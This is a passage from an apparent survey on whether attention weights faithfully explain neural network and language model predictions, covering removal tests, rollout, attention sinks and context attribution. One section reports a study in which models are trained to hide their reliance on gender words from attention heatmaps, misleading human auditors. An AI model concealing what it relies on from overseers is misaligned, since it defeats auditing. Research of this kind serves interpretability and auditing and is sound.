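Explanations can also look different without describing different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those extracted with common words worked about as well on rare words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks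 known to use different components for two different rules. Two attention maps can likewise look different only because they highlight different positions that hold the same information.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from three small language models of explanations that are sufficient but not exhaustive. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step to make the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons showed that the whole group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone.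 Finding one of these subsets would therefore identify a real cause of the change, but not the only possible one.

Such separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results. Alternative attention weights, by contrast, are easier to find when the model is confident. These findings are compatible because the search for alternative weights is for changes that preserve the output, while Yavuz looked for changes that overturn it.

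If a second explanation were enough to discredit the first, it would discredit these circuits as well as attention maps. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who don't require a unique explanation could judge explanations by whether they help to predict or control a network's behavior. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. An attention map would pass such a test if changing the words it highlights changed the prediction more than changing other words did, even if many other maps fitted the same output.

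## Whether predictions depend on what the model attends to

An attention map can be useful even when other maps fit the same prediction, as long as the words it highlights affected the output. To test this, researchers remove either a word the model attends to from the text or a hidden state from the weighted average, then run the model again and measure how the output changes. The two methods can give opposite results on the same model if the encoder mixes information between words.

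### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the attention weights of chosen hidden states to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Because the encoder's output stays the same, the test shows only whether attention ranks the hidden states by importance. This is a lower standard than explaining how the words led to the prediction.

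They used four datasets with five or ten labels each. Some of their classifiers had one attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, averaging words into sentences and then sentences into a document. For the hierarchical models, they tested only the sentence weights. The table shows how often removing a single sentence changed the predicted label in hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

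| Dataset | Labels | Label changed without the most attended sentence | Label changed without a random other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 10 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 5 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 5 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The most attended sentence clearly affects the prediction more than a random one does. But the models still gave at least 85% of texts the same label without it. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer, and they suggest that the evidence is often spread out. For example, several sentences of a question may each show that it is about sport.

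The algebra of the weighted average shows why a heavily weighted item can have little effect. As before, let aₜ be an item's weight, uₜ its score in the output layer, and z = Σ aₜuₜ the output score. Removing item t and rescaling the other weights lowers the output score by

z − z′ = aₜ/(1 − aₜ) · (uₜ − z)

The effect of removing an item depends on both its attention weight and how far its score is from the average. If every sentence in a review is equally favourable, each sentence's score uₜ equals the average z, so removing the most attended sentence does not change the prediction.

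Serrano and Smith then tested whole rankings by removing items from the top down until the predicted label changed. They reasoned that a good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, ranking by gradient, and ranking by gradient multiplied by attention. The gradient here is the rate at which the predicted label's probability rises with an item's attention weight. In a two-label model it is proportional to uₜ, so multiplying it by attention ranks items by aₜuₜ, their contribution to the output.

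Removals ordered by attention often changed the label sooner than removals in random order, but usually later than removals ordered by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was.

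Part of this gap arises because attention weights don't show whether an item supports or opposes the predicted label. Removing items in gradient order starts with those that most favour the label, while removing them in attention order takes out evidence both for and against it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a looser definition of importance that counts influence towards any label. But a reader who sees a heatmap beside a prediction will usually take the highlighted words as reasons for that prediction, so the stricter test is fair for this use.

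The results depended heavily on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over all the words, the label often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed, even though there were at least five possible labels. An explanation that includes hundreds of words is also of little use to a reader. Labels changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its near neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. This supports the view that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many positions, so that no single weight matters much.

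### One text or two

The results above come from classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues compared such tasks with inference between sentences, question answering and translation. The table gives the scores of their models with additive attention before they altered the weights, and the change in points afterward. Scores are accuracies, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

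| Task | Normal score | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (one text) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (one text) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions (two texts) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
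| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform attention weights did not show whether a model trained with attention relies on it. On IMDB, such a model loses 6.3 points when its attention weights are made equal after training, so it relies on attention to some extent.

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between the tasks by arguing that attention over a single text is a gate, which scales each hidden state up or down according to that state's own content. With two texts, the weight on a word in one text also depends on the other text, so attention no longer works as a gate in this sense. They conclude that attention weights in single-text tasks do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

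This conclusion goes too far, because a prediction can depend on a gate. Shuffling the weights greatly changed predictions for Jain and Wallace's positive diabetes notes, which are single texts. The models' architecture better explains the contrast with two-text tasks. In the basic two-text model, separate encoders read the two texts, and the output layer receives only a weighted average of the hidden states from one of them. The other text can influence the output only through the weights, so making them equal removes that influence. On SNLI, the model must then judge how two sentences are related using only one of them, and its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among the three labels.

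Large losses in two-text tasks therefore show that the output depends on the weights, but part of this dependence comes from the design. They do not show that each highlighted word is a reason for the answer. (Vashishth and colleagues also found an exception on the other side: shuffling the weights inside BERT did substantial damage even on single texts.)

They also asked annotators whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction. The annotators said yes for 84% of the ordinary IMDB maps and 98.5% of the bAbI maps. On IMDB, 91% of predictions were correct in the ordinary samples and 84% in the samples with shuffled weights. On bAbI, the figures were 98% and 24%. Annotators found most of the maps sensible in both tasks, but the predictions depended strongly on the weights only in bAbI.

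### Low attention on words the model uses

People who audit a model may want to read a heatmap the other way, taking a low weight as evidence that the model ignored a word. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* shows that this inference is unsafe. The researchers chose a set of words for each task, such as "she" and "Mr", and trained models to solve the task while keeping attention away from them. With A for the total attention on those words, they added this penalty to the training loss:

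R = −λ ln(1 − A)

The penalty is zero when the words receive no attention, 0.69λ when they receive half of it, and 4.6λ when they receive 99%. The table shows the results for a bidirectional LSTM with λ = 0.1.

| Task | Words to avoid | Accuracy without those words | Ordinary model: accuracy (attention on the words) | Penalised model: accuracy (attention on the words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person a physician or a surgeon? | Gender words | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
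| Is this biography about a man or a woman? | Gender words | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (almost 0%) |
| Is this film review positive? (with an unrelated sentence added) | The whole review | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Did this reference letter lead to admission? | Rank and percentile | 74.7% | 77.5% (4.9%) | 76.9% (3.9%) |

The biographies give the clearest evidence because their labels come from the pronouns, and no model trained without the pronouns exceeded 73%. A model with perfect accuracy must therefore be using them, although its heatmap shows almost no attention on them. The method worked less well on the other two tasks. The LSTM lost much of its accuracy on the film reviews. On the reference letters, a stronger penalty removed the attention to the ranks but lowered accuracy to 74.2%, no better than without the ranks. BERT kept its accuracy on all four tasks.

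The models used the words in different ways while giving them little attention. In the LSTM, the encoder passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring positions, so the LSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly when the researchers set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. Another model had no encoder to pass the information along. It made the vectors for the pronouns much larger instead, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers set the attention on them to zero. Larger vectors help because each word contributes the product of its attention and its score, aₜuₜ, so a word with 1% of the attention and a score of 50 contributes as much as a word with half of the attention and a score of 1.

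Zeroing attention weights, as Serrano and Smith did, would therefore not reveal the LSTM's use of gender. An auditor would have to change the input words to detect it.

The researchers also tested whether the maps would mislead people. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each of three models that classified physicians and surgeons. All three models were about 96% accurate, and that accuracy depended partly on gender. The students judged whether gender had influenced each prediction, then rated how well the highlighted words captured what influenced the model, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

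| Model behind the heatmaps | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method | 0% | 1.00 |

The adversarial maps usually put nearly all the attention on one uninformative word, which made the students suspicious. The model trained to avoid attending to gender words still highlighted sensible words, such as "medicine", and the students trusted its maps almost as much as the ordinary ones. The three students' answers agreed almost perfectly, but three people are too few to estimate how often auditors would be misled by such maps.

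The experiment shows that a low attention weight does not prove that a model ignored a word, especially if the people who trained the model want to hide what it uses. Ordinary training does not include the experiment's penalty, so the result does not show that attention weights usually conceal what a model uses.

### High attention on words that count against the prediction

A highlighted word can strongly affect the model's output and still count against its prediction. In the earlier review "charming but dull", the two adjectives received equal attention. Removing "charming" and rescaling the weights raises the probability of "negative" from 0.60 to 0.88, so the model predicted "negative" in spite of that word.

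Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, they find the item x* to which an explanation gives the largest score w, ignoring its sign. They then remove the item and record the change in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

ΔC = f(x)ŷ − f(x without x*)ŷ

The explanation fails the test if w and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever removing the item the model attended to most makes the model more confident. The table shows how often attention and three ways of combining it with its gradient fail on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about pictures (VQA 2.0).

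| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

On the picture questions, the region with the most attention counted against the answer in two cases out of five. Liu and colleagues say this happens mainly because attention weights don't show whether a region counts for or against the answer. Judging by their figures, this seems to be only part of the problem. Multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient reduces failures at least as much as adding the sign alone, even though the scores stay positive and so still don't show which way an item counts. It does this by selecting a different item, so attention must also have been selecting the wrong item in many cases.

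Tests that keep or remove many items at once can miss such failures, because the effect of one misleading item disappears in the average. On two of the picture models, attention did well on these tests even though it failed about 40% of the time. Gradient-based explanations can fail too, with integrated gradients failing 4% of the time on one model and 23% on another. Failures generally became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the models.

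### The same model in two settings

Whether attention tracks importance can also vary within one model. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) studied a system that detects fake voices, which are either computer-generated or recordings of a real person played back to a microphone. In this system, six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements attend to 13 layers of WavLM, a large speech model, so the attention map shows which layers each group draws on.

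Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path and measured how much the equal error rate rose. This is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts fake voices as often as it rejects real ones. If the attention map is faithful, removing the most attended layers should raise this rate the most.

| | Replayed recordings | Computer-generated speech |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a layer's attention and the damage from removing it | 0.62 (p = 0.03) | −0.28 (p = 0.35) |
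| Error rate of the full system | 2.00% | 2.19% |
| Error rate without the whole attention branch | 2.76% | 1.52% |

The attention map was a reasonable guide to which layers mattered for replayed recordings, but there was no evidence that it was for computer-generated speech. The last row suggests that this is because the system needed the attention branch to detect replays but detected generated speech better without it. We should not expect the weights in a branch that does not help the system to show what the system's success depends on.

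The average map barely changed when Won resampled the recordings (the rank correlation between maps was 0.99), so getting the same map again is no evidence that it is faithful. The correlations that test faithfulness are much less certain because they compare only 13 layers. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. These correlations also describe averages over many recordings, so even the better result does not validate the map for a single recording.

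### The limits of removal tests

Removal tests can create inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. A review with a word cut out may be ungrammatical, and a picture with a blank region does not look like a photograph. When the output changes, the cause may be the missing information or the strangeness of the input. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that when methods replace words with zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks, the result reflects how the model extrapolates rather than the word's contribution to the prediction.

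They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. Agreement means its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance. Validity means training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition when words are masked, because it was trained to reconstruct random tokens hidden behind a mask marker.

This remedy has to be built into training, so it cannot help explain an existing model. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three kinds of removal: cutting the item out, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a mask or a blank. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one artificial input, but all three may still differ from anything the model was trained on. The 2021 test that masked the most attended words and then retrained the model avoids this problem, but it measures what the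 retrained model can do without those words, which may not show how the original model used them.

Even when the removals are sound, measures of faithfulness can disagree about which explanation is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this using a model with four inputs that gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. The paper compares three explanations, each of which assigns a number to every input.

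| Explanation | Its top two inputs | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The top one exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but the model keeps only 1 of its 20 points when given just that explanation's two main inputs. The model behaves normally, and its score never rises when an input is removed. The measures disagree because they test different claims: how much each input matters by itself, which inputs are enough, and which inputs the model needs.

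Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers must settle what claim an explanation represents before they can judge whether it is faithful, and that the explanation's use should determine the claim. This is especially necessary for attention maps, which have no stated claim. A researcher who reports that attention passed or failed "a faithfulness test" has chosen which claim to test.

### What a reader can conclude from a heatmap

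Medical coding shows how the evidence a reader needs depends on the claim. Hospital staff read long patient records and choose from more than 140,000 codes for diagnoses and procedures. Software can suggest codes and highlight passages that may support them. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier studies of explainable coding used attention weights to choose which passages to highlight, and that none had tested whether the explanations were faithful.

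Suppose that a model suggests the code for type 2 diabetes and the heatmap highlights "metformin", a diabetes drug.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How to get it here |
|---|---|---|
| The position of "metformin" had the largest attention weight | The map alone | Read the weight |
| The model suggested the code because of "metformin" | An intervention | Remove the word wherever it occurs and see whether the probability of the code falls |
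| The patient has diabetes, and the note supports the code | Validation from outside the model | Have a medical coder check the note for a diagnosis |

To test the claim about the model, the tester should change the word in the note, not just its attention weight, and remove other words for comparison. If the probability stays high without "metformin", the tester should remove it together with words such as "insulin", since either may be enough to keep the probability high. A claim that the model did not use something also needs an intervention. Even if the map puts no weight on "she", a hospital that worries about bias should change the patient's gender throughout the note and compare the suggested codes.

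An intervention cannot show that the model was right to use a word. Doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so a model could depend on the word as the map suggests and still assign the wrong code. As an outside check, Edin and colleagues used 302 hospital cases in which annotators had marked the text that justified each code. The check is imperfect because the annotators did not mark every relevant passage. If a note mentions hypertension several times, they may have marked only the first mention, and a map that highlights a later one would look wrong.

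A coder who uses the heatmap only to find the relevant passage does not need all of this evidence, because they can read the passage and judge it directly, whether or not the model depended on it. But a hospital needs the intervention if it wants to know whether the model will work for patients whose notes never mention metformin.

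## Whether the findings hold for transformers and large language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most research on whether attention explains predictions tested encoder models on classification. Today's language models generate text one token at a time and have dozens of attention layers. As with recurrent classifiers, the two main obstacles are that the model mixes information between words and that different attention weights can produce the same output. But researchers have also found that they can use some attention heads to identify which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, provided they first measure which heads are reliable.

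### Many maps of mixed tokens

Jain and Wiegreffe counted about 160,000 attention patterns for a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters and a prompt of only 100 tokens. Each pattern is one token's set of weights in one head. Each token in such a model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the patterns contain about 8 million weights.

Attention weights in transformers are also harder to trace to individual words than those in the LSTM classifiers, because every attention layer mixes information from different words again. A weight in the tenth layer applies to a vector that nine earlier layers have already mixed with others.

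Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT, which has 12 layers, mixes information from different tokens in its hidden vectors. They computed how sensitive each vector was to each input token, as a share of its total sensitivity to all the tokens. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so the final figure is still about six times an equal share. But for 30% of the vectors in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share.

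A learned linear transformation, followed by a search for the nearest input token, still recovered the original token from 93% of the final vectors. A late vector at "film" can therefore still be identified as "film", although most of its sensitivity is to other words. An attention map is correct to label that position "film", but a high weight there does not mean that the model mainly used the word "film".

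Residual connections cause the opposite problem: a token's vector reaches the next layer even if no head attends to it.

### Different weights, identical output

In the two-label classifiers, alternative weights had to preserve only one output score. A transformer head outputs a whole vector, which is harder to preserve. Brunner and colleagues' proof gives the text length needed to guarantee that exact alternatives exist.

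Let a be the row of weights that a head assigns to T tokens. Let U be a matrix with one row per token, containing the vector that the token would contribute if it had all the weight. The head's output is then aU. Changing the weights from a to a + d leaves the output exactly the same if

dU = 0

The changes d that satisfy this equation form the left null space of U. Its dimension is T minus the rank of U, and the rank cannot exceed r, the number of components in the head's value vectors. The weights can therefore change in at least T − r independent directions, or T − r − 1 if they must still sum to 1.

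Take four tokens and value vectors with two components, with these rows in U:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of U | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | |
| First set of weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Second set of weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Effective attention for both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

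To preserve both components of the output and the sum of the weights, a change must satisfy

d₁ + d₃ = 0

d₂ + d₃ = 0

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ = 0

The only solutions are multiples of (−1, −1, 1, 1), which gives the expected 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 free dimension. Adding 0.3 times this vector to the first set of weights gives the second. Both sets produce the same head output, so everything the network computes from that output is also the same.

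The value vectors in the standard BERT model have 64 components, so other attention patterns with exactly the same head output are guaranteed to exist only for texts of more than 65 tokens. For a head with 128 components and a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the attention weights can vary in at least 9,871 dimensions without changing the head's output. Even in short texts, different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction, because later layers may discard a change in the head's output.

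Like Jain and Wallace's search, the proof does not account for how the model computes its weights. If the keys are fixed and have few components, varying the query can produce only a limited range of score patterns, so the model may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore argues that the number of components in the key vectors also affects whether the weights are unique.

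To obtain effective attention, Brunner and colleagues subtract a projection from the weights:

effective attention = a − (projection of a onto the left null space of U)

Both sets of weights in the table have the same effective attention, which gives token 4 zero weight because that token's vector is zero. In BERT, effective attention is identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. Effective attention also removes the conspicuous peak that raw attention has in BERT's middle layers on the marker that separates two passages.

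As in the example of the charming and witty film, effective attention does not show how the head divided its weight, and it ranks token 3 highest even when that token's weight was only 0.1. Its values can be negative and need not sum to 1. For example, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) become (0.52, −0.18, 0.33, 0). Naim and Asher propose a variant, efficient attention, that keeps the sum at 1. Its values can still be negative, contrary to their argument, since their formula turns the same weights into (0.6, −0.1, 0.25, 0.25).

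### Accurate models with very different attention

Alternative attention patterns that are mathematically possible would matter less if training always led to the same one. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using sequences of nested brackets, where both the right answer and a sensible way to find it are known. If a closing bracket comes right after "{", it must be "}". A readable attention map would highlight the last unmatched opening bracket, which here is "{".

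Wen and colleagues trained small transformers with two layers and one head per layer. All reached at least 97% accuracy on new sequences like those in training, but most did not learn the readable pattern. To measure how much the patterns varied, they trained 40 models from different random starting points and summed the squared differences between pairs of second-layer attention maps for the same sequence.

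| Maps compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Trained models with position information | 2.20 |
| Trained models without position information | 2.27 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |

The trained models' maps therefore differed from one another nearly as much as random maps do, although each may accurately describe its own model. The maps varied much less when Wen and colleagues restricted the first layer to passing on each bracket's type and depth, with the average difference falling to 0.24.

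Wen and colleagues' theory explains why so many attention patterns work. A matched pair such as "( )" has no bearing on what comes next, so the pair's contributions only have to cancel. Many combinations of attention weights and value vectors achieve this, including equal attention to every bracket. When they fixed the attention to be uniform, the model still exceeded 99% accuracy. Its attention map is the same for every sequence of a given length, so it doesn't show how the model solves the task.

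The bracket task is artificial, and Wen and colleagues do not rule out that readable patterns can emerge elsewhere. They criticize only methods that examine one component by itself, and say their criticism does not contradict work that reconstructs a whole circuit.

### Tracing attention back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to solve the mixing problem by following attention from the last layer back to the input. They average the heads in each layer into one grid of weights, W, and account for the residual connection by mixing W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token passing on its own vector:

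A = ½W + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies these grids together, so that after layer L the result is

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A₁

Suppose a two-layer model processes "dull film". In the first layer, "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "dull" and 0.2 to itself, while "dull" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "film" divides its attention equally between the two words. After adjusting for residual connections, the weight "film" places on "dull" is 0.4 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second.

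Information from "dull" can reach the final vector at "film" directly in the second layer or through "film" in the first. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results, which gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, so the smallest weight on each route limits how much that route can carry, for a total of 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65.

| Method | "dull" | "film" |
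|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in the second layer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rollout | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Flow | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Because flow computes each word's value separately, the values can sum to more than 1, and flow distinguishes less sharply between words.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. On 2,000 sentences, they compared each method's ranking of the words with the effect of replacing each word with an unknown-word marker. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, compares rankings.

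| Method | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are much better than raw attention in the last layer, which researchers often use for heatmaps. But raw attention in the first layer, where little information has mixed between tokens, does almost as well as either. The gains nearly disappeared in sentiment classification with DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

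The methods track only attention and the residual connection, and they assume that each contributes half. They leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks that transform each vector between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information between inputs, not of how the hidden states change.

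In language models, early tokens are visible to every later token, so Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will both favour the start of the text. The computation needed for flow also grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models and tested whether it could find the passage relevant to a question. Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output.

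Rollout can score well on one test and poorly on another. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. When they blacked out the regions that each explanation ranked highest, rollout on a vision transformer scored 0.21 (lower is better), while gradient-based maps on three other networks scored between 0.43 and 0.53. The ordering reversed when they blurred the regions instead. A method that masks random parts of the image and records the output, without using the network's internals, scored about 0.1 on all the networks.

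### Weighting attention by what it carries

A large weight on a short vector may add less to a head's output than a small weight on a long one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore multiply each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the vector it applies to:

score of token t = aₜ‖Uₜ‖

Here Uₜ is the token's row of U. In the four-token example, the first set of weights gives scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.14 and 0, and the second gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.57 and 0. Like effective attention, the scores don't depend on the weight given to token 4, but they still differ between the two sets of weights the head might have used.

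In BERT, the separator marker often has large attention weights, but its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words mainly through the length of their vectors, which an ordinary heatmap of attention weights doesn't show. A word's rank from most to least frequent had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

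Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the scores on German-to-English translation by comparing them with human word alignments. For the English word the model was reading, they took the German word with the highest score.

| Method | Alignment error, average over layers | Alignment error, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 68.5 | 29.8 |
| Attention weights × vector length | 60.4 | 25.0 |

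The best layer also had the highest average score, so a user could have found it without knowing the correct alignments. Its error rate was lower than one dedicated word-alignment program's (28.4) but not lower than another's (21.0). This is evidence that the scores describe what attention gathers, but not that they explain why the model chose a word.

A vector's length is never negative, so the scores cannot show whether a token counted for or against a prediction. Lopardo and colleagues' formulas showed the same limit in raw attention. If two tokens contribute long vectors in opposite directions, both receive high scores even though the vectors cancel. The calculation also covers only the attention block. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) criticises it for overlooking the rest of the transformer, and uses later methods that combine vector lengths with rollout or also follow each token's contribution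 through the feed-forward networks.

Another approach combines attention with the gradient of the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such methods generally outperform attention alone. However, Huang and Chan note that for generated text, these methods have to produce a new explanation for every token.

### Attention sinks

Large language models direct much of their attention to the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text with no meaning of its own. This is a more extreme version of BERT's attention to its separator marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement of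 a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token's share averaged 46.7% across layers and was 83% in one layer.

This pattern, known as an attention sink, arises partly because softmax forces every head's weights to sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the first token had the shortest. Attending to the first token therefore changes the representation very little, which is close to switching the head off.

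Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of tokens. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tested the effect with and without the opening marker. Without the marker, the change spread much further into the other tokens' vectors. Their explanation also implies that sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both patterns.

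A sink can make an attention map misleading. A map that includes the first token highlights a marker that contributed almost nothing to the content. If a researcher removes that token and rescales the remaining weights, a nearly inactive head can appear to attend strongly to other tokens. For example, if a head gives 0.98 of its attention to the first token, 0.015 to "dull" and 0.005 to "film", rescaling raises the weight on "dull" to 0.75.

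Removal tests don't show that the marker was evidence for the answer either. Deleting the first few tokens from a model's working memory can make its output collapse, but this happens because the model needs somewhere to put its unused attention. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites newer work arguing that attention sinks such as this marker carry structured information about the whole input, which affects what the model writes.

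### Finding the context behind an answer

People often ask a language model questions about documents they provide, and they may want to know which passages affected the answer. Researchers call identifying these passages context attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a passage as influential if removing it makes the model's original answer less probable. This definition allows a direct test of attention. Attention weights averaged over all heads identified influential passages well for some models but poorly for others, including Phi-3.5-mini.

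Their alternative, whose results on the kicker question appeared earlier, gives each head its own coefficient:

score of passage s = Σₗ Σₕ cₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples to learn the coefficients c from removals, as described earlier. In each example, they hid a random set of tokens 32 times, with each set containing half of the tokens on average.

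This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, while methods that remove passages separately for every answer need at least 32 runs to do as well. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned for the specific task. The method also traced the final answers of a reasoning model, a distilled DeepSeek-R1, back to the intermediate steps it had written.

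Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used the scores to discard less important passages before asking the model again. On questions that require information from two passages among many distractors, this improved the answers more than discarding passages by average attention did.

The results are good evidence that attention weights contain information about what influenced a language model's answer. They do not show that ordinary attention maps are reliable explanations, because the method uses removal experiments to learn which heads to trust.

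The scores are also limited by the removals used to compute them. Suppose two passages each contain the answer, and the model answers correctly if it sees either. Removing only one changes nothing, but when passages are removed at random, each gets a score of 0.5 because the other is missing half the time. A user would be wrong to read 0.5 as the effect of deleting that passage alone.

A passage can influence a model's answer without supporting it, so a user who wants a citation still has to read the passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that the usual measures of influence compare probabilities and do not directly test whether the answer is correct. A model that learned a fact in training may give the same answer without the passage, even though the passage fully supports it.

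### What a head does in general

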